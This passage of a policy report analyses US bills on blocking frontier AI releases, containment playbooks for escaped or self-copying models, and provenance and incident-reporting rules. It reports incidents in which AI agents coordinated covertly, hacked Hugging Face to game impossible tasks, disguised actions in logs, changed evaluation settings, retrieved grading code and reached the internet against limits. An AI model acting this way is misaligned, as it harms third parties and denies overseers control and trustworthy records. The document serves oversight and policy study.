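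Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

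| Proposal or practice | Who tests | Who may stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June framework | CAISI | The developer only |
| Executive order of 2 June | The government, if the developer agrees | The developer only, on paper |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Qualified third parties | A government agency |
| Anthropic's October draft | Independent evaluators | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
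| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The federal government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |

The MONITOR Act differs from the other two bills in what happens when the government does nothing. A slow regulator delays every model if developers need approval, but lets dangerous models through if the government has to issue an order to stop them. OpenAI's rule for missed deadlines clearly favors release.

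The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs describes the power to stop models as targeted, for emergencies in which a model poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim thinks the bill is the strongest of the three, partly because it would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency orders would be available almost at once. For more than a year, the Commerce Secretary could therefore halt a model before most of the testing system meant to inform that decision was in place.

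None of the three bills is likely to become law in its present form. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats then take control, which should help the Democratic sponsors of all three, although President Trump could veto whatever passes. Meanwhile, the administration continues to set requirements itself. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, a White House task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

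### The case for a power to block

A company has a strong reason to play down a bad test result if it has spent heavily on a model and a competitor is about to release a similar one. OpenAI acknowledges this pressure in the June framework, where it predicts that recursive self-improvement will increase competition between developers and says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the safeguards. Yet it leaves each release decision to the developer, so publishing the findings would embarrass a reckless company but would not stop the release.

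In Senate testimony in May 2023, Altman went further than the blueprint, proposing an agency that would license the most powerful models and could take a licence away. He told Axios in September 2026 that he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after that hearing. He said it had not done so because the technology moved fast and lawmakers feared slowing innovation.

The power matters most for open-weight models. The government can order a company to switch off a closed model, and the 19-day withdrawal of Fable showed that such an order works. Nobody can recall an open-weight model's weights after release, so intervention is useful only beforehand, when OpenAI's plan offers only a recommendation. A court case like the one in Anthropic's October draft would also have to end, or at least produce a temporary order, before the developer published the weights.

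The June withdrawal is another argument for a law. A government frightened by a model will look for a way to stop it, as Mowshowitz expected and the Commerce Department soon showed. A law could at least require the government to state its reasons, apply published standards and allow appeals. Ball says that even committed libertarians in the cryptocurrency industry came to prefer clear regulation after they experienced arbitrary enforcement under President Biden. He does not conclude that the government should approve each model, but the argument for clear rules also applies to the power to stop models, which the government already exercises.

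### The case against

Delay is expensive because, as Ball explains, developers recover a large part of the cost of training a frontier model in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four months, Anthropic lost about a sixth of it to the withdrawal. Ball also worries about the wider economy, because companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to the whole world. He thinks that if investors came to believe the government would limit the best models to a hundred or so approved firms, a panic could spread well beyond the AI industry.

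Blocking a model can also make people less safe. Defenders can't use a blocked model, and developers learn how to improve safeguards partly by watching what users do. Fable's public version had very strict safeguards, and Ball thinks Anthropic could have learned from its use how to make them less obstructive without losing protection. He also worries that if only the government and a few large companies can use the strongest models in the meantime, people who already have a great deal of power will gain more.

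These are good arguments against long or unexplained delays, but weaker ones against a short halt to repair a specific safeguard, which a well-run test would usually lead to. A greater difficulty is that nobody can yet precisely define a safe model. The FAA applies standards based on decades of accidents and engineering experience, whereas an AI regulator would have to make many decisions on judgement alone. The regulator would also have an incentive to be too strict, because the public would blame it for a disaster caused by a model it had approved but would rarely notice the benefits of one it had delayed.

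Ball doubts that regulation should target individual models, because laboratories make many models and change them often, and in future the weights might change every day and differ between users. He would prefer certified private bodies to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. He notes that customers and insurers might avoid a laboratory without a certificate even if the law did not require one. Under the SAFE AI Act, models are tested before internal use begins. Both the Act and OpenAI's thresholds for repeat evaluations would be hard to apply to a model that changes constantly.

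A power to block can also be used for political ends. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch" and thinks this explains Anthropic's October draft. Requiring a court order would protect against such abuse, but Anthropic's version would make it slow and difficult to stop even a model everyone agreed was dangerous. The Commerce Secretary could instead issue a short emergency order that expired unless a court confirmed it within days. That would suit the June case, in which the government acted quickly and never had to explain itself in public.

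### Whether testing would protect the largest firms

Crews, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects to the arrangement regardless of who has the final say. He argues that research subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships "artificially elevate a handful of dominant firms", and that joint government-industry programmes are prone to being steered by the regulated companies. He cites The Economist's observation that alarm about AI can make commercial sense for dominant firms. He would rather limit the government's own use of AI and leave risk to private insurance, contracts and competition. Insurance could help with ordinary losses, but an epidemic could cost far more than any insurer or AI company could pay.

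In his September statement for OpenAI, Lehane answered that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems", not to start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He added that a public framework should reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories now largely write their own rules for managing the risks.

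Sparing small firms the cost of compliance does little to prevent regulatory capture, which is easier when a regulator deals with only about five companies and recruits its experts from them. Aviation regulation, which Anthropic recommends as a model, shows the risk. The FAA had full power to block the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had come to depend on Boeing's judgement and let the company's own employees do much of the certification work. The plane entered service in 2017. Two of them crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the plane only after regulators in China and Europe had done so.

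The events of 2026 only partly fit the theory of regulatory capture. The first companies whose releases the government restricted were Anthropic and OpenAI, the two that critics most often accuse of wanting regulation for their own benefit. But the executive order lets developers help choose the trusted partners who get new models early, and during the limited release of GPT-5.6, a small group of companies could use a model that their competitors could not. Such favouritism would worry Crews at least as much as the cost of compliance.

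Lehane's reply also doesn't address a company about to reach the frontier. It would face its first mandatory evaluation with less money than its competitors and no established relationship with CAISI. OpenAI's missed-deadline rule would help such a company by preventing it from getting stuck in a queue behind larger ones. Under the MONITOR Act, it might have to wait for approval while its competitors continued to sell their existing models.

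## Plans for containing a dangerous model after release

Tests before release will miss some dangers, and some developers will publish a model whatever the tests find. As the fourth safeguard in its April paper, OpenAI wants the US government to have "coordinated playbooks" ready for dangerous AI systems already in circulation, SiliconANGLE reports. These playbooks are response plans that companies and agencies agree on in advance.

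OpenAI's containment plans are meant for systems that nobody can easily recall, either because their weights are public or because they act autonomously and can copy themselves. OpenAI draws on cybersecurity and public health, where responders often limit the harm from a threat they can't eliminate.

The idea has not got much further. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) placed the playbooks among "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin to consider. In the June framework, it only asked agencies to study them, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

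### When the weights are public

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer can't recall an open-weight model, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that copies spread quickly. Responders therefore have to work through the other companies that handle the copies, or protect the likely targets.

Suppose a laboratory releases a large open-weight model, and ten days later outside researchers discover that it can write working exploits for software that many hospitals use. The quickest response would be to remove the hosted copies. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where many people download models, and inference providers, which run models for paying customers, could take it down the same day. That would stop casual users and people without the hardware to run it themselves, but it would not affect copies that people had already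 downloaded, file-sharing networks, or websites in countries whose governments refused to help.

Cloud companies could also refuse to let customers run the model on rented computers. The largest open-weight models need several specialised chips at once, which few individuals own. But a cloud company can't normally see what its customers are running, and a smaller model such as Qwen 3.6 doesn't need the cloud. Limiting access to computing power would work best against someone who needed many copies of a large model for a big automated attack.

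The most useful step would probably be to warn the hospitals and fix their software. The responders could run the model, list the flaws it finds and ask the software's makers to patch those first. The patches would protect hospitals even from people with private copies of the model. If the danger were biological, the equivalent steps would be stricter DNA screening, closer monitoring for outbreaks and new vaccines, most of which take much longer than a patch.

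Takedowns also affect legitimate users. Most users of a popular model are harmless, and some are defenders looking for the same flaws as the attackers. If the attackers already have private copies, removing the model from public platforms could hurt defenders more than attackers. Removal also achieves little when other models can do the same things. The security expert Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that nothing in the July break-in was exclusive to OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models. If he is right, a playbook written for one model would soon be out of date, and planners should prepare for a type of capability instead.

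### When a system can copy itself

An agent that has escaped from a test environment may still be easy to stop if its model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch the model off wherever the agent has been acting. A system that has copied its own weights to other computers is hard to stop because it can keep running there.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute used a benchmark called RepliBench to test whether AI models had the skills to copy themselves. The best models of the time could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of poorly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Models have improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to what they can do now, but the results do suggest where responders could intervene. A self-copying system needs computers, and money or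 stolen accounts to get them. Cloud companies can suspend accounts, payment firms can freeze funds, and administrators can disconnect compromised machines and replace stolen passwords.

The closest precedent is probably Conficker, a computer worm that infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008. Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to block the addresses the worm's makers could use to send it instructions. The group largely succeeded, so the makers could do little with the infected machines. But millions of machines stayed infected for years because nobody could make their owners clean them.

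A capable AI system would be harder to contain than the Conficker worm, which could only follow its programming. The AI might switch methods whenever responders blocked one. With internet access, it could also read any playbook they had published, so they would have to keep their detection methods secret. They could also never be sure they had found every copy.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, examined what governments could do if containment failed. The options included shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions. These would be enormously destructive and might not work, which is a strong argument for preparing to act early, while a system has only a few copies.

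### What a usable playbook must settle

Another RAND report from 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, covers detecting an incident, escalating it to the right people and containing it. Takedowns, patches and account suspensions belong to the containment stage, and they are of little use if officials spend the first two days debating whether there is an emergency.

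A playbook therefore needs a clear trigger. Public health has a good one. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak if it answers yes to at least two of four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

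Officials can act before there is proof of a disaster. A trigger for AI could similarly depend on whether a system is acting outside the limits its developer set, whether the developer can stop it, whether it is spreading, and whether it could do severe harm.

The definitions that companies already use are less suitable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition is sensible, but the best opportunity to contain the model may have passed by the time it applies. The framework's example of severe harm, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, would come even later.

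The playbook should also name one lead agency for each kind of emergency, with a deputy who can act at any hour. In the United States, CAISI has expertise in the models, CISA deals with cyber emergencies, and the health agencies deal with outbreaks. An open-weight model that was helping people make a pathogen would concern all of them. The playbook should also specify who can declare the emergency over, because companies losing money will want it to end quickly.

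A platform can remove a model under its own terms of service, but the government would need a law or a court order to force an unwilling platform to do so. There is also precedent for the government acting directly. In 2021, after hackers compromised Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world, a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete the hackers' malicious code from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in, and the order covered only computers in the United States. Agencies could draft applications for similar orders in advance, so that a judge could decide within hours.

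The remaining requirements are easier to meet. Responders need up-to-date contacts at the developers, cloud companies and hosting platforms, and a way to reach them that still works if an intruder can read a company's email. The real-time hub that OpenAI proposed for cyber warnings could provide both the contact list and the means of communication.

They also need to practise. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic starting in China. It revealed confusion over which agency was in charge. Covid-19 arrived a few months later, before the government had fixed the problem.

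### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws. According to the company's statement in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it had reduced the models' usual refusals of hacking requests for the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed much of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for another research group, Redwood Research. Together with the two companies' announcements, their report gives this sequence:

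- **8 July:** OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation from each other. That evening some of them began using an unsanctioned message board, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours.
- **11 July:** Agents began to attack Hugging Face. By the afternoon about 700 were taking part.
- **12 July:** Many of the agents' runs ended early in the day, and the attack wound down.
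- **13 to 19 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an AI agent in its systems.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Some agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task.

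OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They did not look into earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. They spent six days on its premises and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. Because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

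In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. This complicates response planning because responders normally reconstruct an attack from logs, which may be less trustworthy when the attacker is a capable AI system that expects someone to read them.

### Who noticed and who could act

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and contained it there. OpenAI identified its models as the source only after an investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not know why so many runs had ended on 12 July, so it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI deliberately stopped the agents then. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, OpenAI says that a week later, on 19 July, five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

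Each company had only part of the authority needed to end the incident. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't switch off the agents, and OpenAI, which could, apparently did not realise at first what they were doing. Even a simple playbook would have helped, because Hugging Face could then have called the handful of companies with models capable of such an attack and asked each to check its agents. As far as is publicly known, no government official gave orders to either company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued afterwards that the government "needs visibility" into what AI companies are building and what their systems are doing. In an emergency, officials would also need to be able to act on what they saw.

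OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff assess how serious an incident is and response teams investigate and contain it. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for its most capable models, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. That process may work for release decisions but is much too slow for an attack in progress. In August OpenAI said that it was working on clearer rules for "who can stop a run or approve restarting it" (Zinner, 2026, *What Would It Take to Restart?*), so the rules in July were presumably not clear enough.

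Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to descriptions of the agents as "rogue" or beyond human control. She argued that people were confusing autonomy with a badly specified goal, because OpenAI had told the models to attack software and given them the tools. She may well be right about the cause, and it should influence how developers train and test their models. It matters less for containment, because Hugging Face had to stop the same attack whatever caused it.

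### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that some experts thought the models might have reached the level at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause development. In August, the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The pause applied only to models it intended to deploy, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI also rearranged its networks so that a single compromised task could not give an agent internet access.

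These changes did not prevent another breach. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access contacted a public chatbot. The breach did little harm, but it tested OpenAI's ability to stop a model it was monitoring. According to Zinner's account of the company's incident report, monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

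OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the model and started over. During the pause, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had decided against releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI described its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and if the monitors detect that a model has got online anyway, the job stops automatically. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, however, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The automatic stop addresses that problem better, but it depends on the monitors, which had underestimated some other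 attempts to reach the internet that OpenAI later found in its logs.

The halt system also works only on jobs that OpenAI controls. It could stop a repeat of the July attack if the company noticed in time, but not a stolen copy of the model, an open-weight model or another developer's agents. The April paper's playbooks are supposed to cover those cases. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

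In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those aviation and nuclear power companies produce. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", since each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

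The September model had a safety case of sorts. As OpenAI summarised it, the case depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so. The first assumption was wrong and the second was only partly right. Zinner notes that the summary did not cover what should happen after a breach, although the full document may have. A good safety case should include a containment plan because its other assumptions may be wrong.

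Another question is who decides when training can resume. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that containment failures were engineering problems, which a laboratory should solve by finding the cause, fixing it and improving its process. He also welcomed outside safety auditors. Zinner asks whether those auditors would see the evidence before the laboratory restarted or only afterwards. They should see it before, at least after a serious breach, because the company loses money every day that it waits.

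### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Foreseeability is likely to be disputed. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" in July, which helps its defence. But it was testing how well its models could hack, with weakened refusals, so it had good reason to expect them to try things that ordinary models would not. The company will find it harder to call a later incident unforeseeable, because it said in the same statement that it expected such events to become more common.

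A lawsuit that comes four months after an attack is too late to contain it, but the threat of being sued gives developers a reason to prepare. The court case could also reveal who at OpenAI knew about the agents' behaviour and who could have stopped them.

### Whether government could act without the company

YLH's *Policy Analysis*, a critique on a personal website, objects that OpenAI proposes playbooks involving the government but does not propose giving it the power to act without companies' cooperation. OpenAI would then be a necessary partner in containing a danger it had helped to create. A second version of the critique calls this "regulatory capture written into the emergency plan". Nemitz doubts that the playbooks are a genuine proposal, because OpenAI has lobbied so hard against regulation.

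OpenAI does not seem to have answered this criticism directly, but there is a reasonable defence. Any plan has to rely on the developer to some extent, because the developer knows the model best and can switch off a hosted version faster than anyone else. For an open-weight model, cooperation from the platforms and cloud companies matters much more than cooperation from the developer. The US government also has some power already. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and the FBI's 2021 operation shows that a court can authorise action on private computers.

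OpenAI has also moved some way towards legal duties. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which draws on the July break-in, argues that governments should require developers, inference providers and other companies that deploy AI to secure the systems they control. That goes beyond coordination, but a duty to secure a system is different from a duty to shut it down on an official's order.

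The critics are therefore right about the hardest case, in which a developer or host could stop a dangerous system but refuses. Public health agencies usually rely on voluntary cooperation too, but they can generally order a quarantine when someone refuses to isolate. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power over frontier developers. A playbook would still need separate legal authority over platforms and cloud companies that hold copies of other developers' models.

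## Provenance records and incident reports

In July 2026 Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it apparently didn't know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward. Two of the April blueprint's safeguards would make such facts easier to establish. The "AI trust stack" would attach verifiable records to AI systems' outputs and actions. An incident reporting system would alert the authorities when something went wrong or nearly did.

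Companies have worked for years on one part of the trust stack, showing whether a picture or recording came from an AI system, and the tools are in wide use. The newer part, showing which agent took an action and on whose behalf, is mostly still at the design stage.

### Signed metadata

OpenAI combines signed metadata called Content Credentials with a watermark called SynthID for images, and increasingly for audio. Content Credentials follow an open standard from C2PA, an industry coalition. When ChatGPT generates an image, OpenAI's software writes a short record of which tool made it. The software also computes a hash of the image, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone with a suitable viewer can check that the record came from OpenAI and that the image has not changed since.

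A valid signature proves who signed a file, but the signed record can still be false. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6 III camera. The cryptography worked correctly, but a photographer had found that the camera's multiple exposure mode could make it sign a picture it had not taken.

More often the record is lost, because screenshots don't copy it and many websites strip metadata from uploads. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that it was fake, in a description viewers had to open. In a larger audit published the same month by the newsletter Indicator, platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts. People therefore can't tell from a missing credential whether a picture is genuine. Credentials are most useful to people who want to prove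 where their own work came from, such as a news agency's photographers.

### Watermarks

OpenAI uses SynthID, a watermarking tool developed by Google DeepMind, so that a signal remains when the metadata is lost. In an image, the watermark is a pattern of pixel changes that a detector can find but people can't see. It usually survives cropping and compression. In text, the software slightly shifts the model's choices between plausible words, which leaves a statistical pattern in a long passage. A short factual answer offers too few choices for this to work well, and a thorough paraphrase or translation destroys most of the pattern.

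A watermark also carries less information than a signed record. It can show that a particular company's system probably made an image, but it reveals little about when or for whom.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a determined person can remove image watermarks. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, an attack that works without knowledge of the watermark's design or access to its detector. Against the most robust type they tested, it cut the best detection rate to 43%. The same year, the winners of a watermark removal contest at the NeurIPS conference reported removing 95.7% of the marks with little visible damage to the images.

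Forgery may be the more worrying failure. In a February 2026 report, Microsoft compared 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and digital fingerprints, and warned of attacks that make real material look artificial. Somebody could use an AI editor to change a few unimportant pixels in a genuine photograph of a war crime so that platforms label it as AI-made.

Watermarks still have some use despite these tests, because most people who share AI-generated pictures never try to remove the watermark. But the April paper focuses mainly on people who intend serious harm, and they are the most likely to try. They can also use an open-weight image model without a watermark. Users of the early versions of Stable Diffusion could turn off its watermark by deleting a line of code.

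### Provenance rules in California and the European Union

Provenance is one of the few subjects in the April paper for which binding rules were already scheduled. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on 2 August 2026 after the legislature postponed it by seven months. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure of the company, the system and the time of creation in images, video and audio, and must offer the public a free tool to detect it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

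The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on the same day. Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, although the EU gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. A voluntary code of practice explains how to mark this content. OpenAI supports the code and says it is extending its provenance measures to more kinds of output, including text, which California's law does not cover.

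Both laws require only what is technically feasible. California's law calls for a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but the tests above suggest that nobody can yet make one that withstands a skilled attacker. A company will probably comply by using the best available methods, even if they often fail.

The failure the Washington Post found should be easier to correct. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to check uploads for provenance data and show users what they find, and will bar them from knowingly removing it.

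### Logs of what agents do

Neither set of marking rules requires a record of an agent's actions. The AI Act separately requires logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed most of the rules for those systems to December 2027.

An ordinary log is poor evidence because whoever runs the computer can edit it. The *VAP Framework* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main technical standards body, argues that such logs lack the cryptographic guarantees that investigators and other organisations need. Anyone may submit a draft, so it has no official standing. It sets out how to use only existing cryptographic methods to create a record of an AI system's decisions that outsiders can verify.

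Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent sends $80,000 to a fraudster. With a log of the kind these proposals describe, the evidence would build up like this:

1. Before the agent starts, a manager signs a credential stating that it may pay approved suppliers up to $100,000.
2. Each time the agent uses a tool, the payment software records the action, the time, the model and the credential. The software does this itself and does not rely on the agent's account.
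3. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would break every later link.
4. Once an hour the manufacturer sends the latest hash to an outside body. The hash reveals nothing about the payments, but it stops the manufacturer from quietly rewriting the whole log.
5. When the bank disputes the payment, the manufacturer discloses the entries about that supplier and proves that they belong to the original log, without showing the rest.

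In this case the log would show that the agent stayed below its limit but paid somebody not on the approved list. The bank would learn nothing about the other suppliers.

In *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, South (2025) argues that developers should build privacy and verification into the same systems. One of the thesis's tools is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove a statement about its data or model without revealing either. A developer could in principle keep its model's weights secret and still prove that the model answering a customer is the one that passed a safety test. For the largest models, though, producing such a proof for every answer still takes far too much computing.

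Cryptography can show that nobody changed a log entry, but not that the entry was accurate to begin with or that the log contains everything the agent did. In the July break-in, the agents sometimes disguised what they were doing, so a tamper-proof log of their own descriptions would have preserved the disguise. Network records made outside the agents' control would have been more useful.

Such records would have helped Hugging Face only if it could connect the intruder to a company. If responsible developers made their agents carry a signed identifier, a victim would at least know whom to contact. But an agent that has escaped its limits may well drop the identifier, and criminals would never use one. Websites could turn away agents without identifiers, but that wouldn't stop an attacker from breaking in.

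Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, an essay by a university librarian, calls the trust stack a beginning but objects that OpenAI describes a technical architecture without saying "who curates, who preserves, who arbitrates disputes over origin and attribution". The objection is fair. In the imaginary case, somebody has to keep the hourly hashes for years, and a court or arbitrator has to decide what an $80,000 mistake by an authorised agent means for the bank. Privacy also depends on these decisions, because even with good cryptography, a log is not very private if companies must keep it for ten years and show it to any official who asks.

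### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Provenance records help to reconstruct known events, while the April paper's incident reporting system is meant to uncover unknown ones, including near misses, which have no victim to report them.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses, and it began after news of one failed to reach another airline. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

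The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database, and send out alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who files within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, as long as it was unintentional. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Operators have to report accidents to a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. The programme now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

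Some of the conditions for this success also exist in AI. Developers test similar models in similar ways, so they can learn from one another's mistakes. In 2026, models from four companies broke into outside systems during tests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's agents had also been involved in a months-long breakout before the attack on Hugging Face. A report on that episode could have helped other AI developers, as United's warning might have helped TWA.

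Anonymity is much harder to achieve for frontier AI developers than for airline crews. There are thousands of crews but only about five such developers, and a description of the test, the model or the computing cluster would often be enough to identify the company. A neutral recipient is also hard to find. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the department that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A company reporting an embarrassing near miss would have good reason to wonder who else in the department might read the report.

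The incentives to report also differ. A pilot who reports a mistake gets some protection in return. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility for the July attack, and California sued the company in November. Aviation's protection does not cover accidents, so it would not have applied to that attack, and it would be wrong to let a company escape liability by confessing. But protection could reasonably apply to the earlier escapes, if they harmed nobody and the company reported them within days.

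Aviation also collects reports from individuals, while OpenAI's proposal covers reports from companies. Engineers who watch agents every day will know of many near misses that never reach the legal department. SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel and protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but most near misses would not meet that standard. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A scheme that accepted confidential reports from anyone working on a frontier model, including contractors, would be closer to aviation's system.

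Confidential reports are a poor way to learn from a serious failure, though, because outsiders can't check the lessons. An article from Duke University backs a proposal to give CAISI an incident review function modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings after a crash. The independent investigation of the July break-in was only a partial version of this, because OpenAI set its limits.

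### What developers have to report

The existing duties look more like aviation's rules for accidents than its system for near misses. The table compares them with the June framework. The European entry refers to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient |
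|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Theft or alteration of a model's weights, or loss of control, that kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
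| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | The same kinds of event | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | (a) Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; (b) a serious cybersecurity breach; (c) a death; (d) serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2 days for (a), 5 for (b), 10 for (c), 15 for (d) | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
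| June framework | Critical safety incidents involving deployed models, including dangerous behaviour and unauthorised access to weights | None given | None named |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is hurt, so if thieves copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anybody with them, the developer would not have to report it. Legislators narrowed some of the law's originally broader categories to events that cause harm, according to the Assembly's analysis.

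New York has largely copied California's definitions but sets a much shorter reporting deadline, according to the Wikipedia entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The incident reports are short. They must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California asks for the same four things, so a developer could send nearly the same document to both states. Neither list includes the cause or what the company has done to prevent a repeat, which other developers would most want to know.

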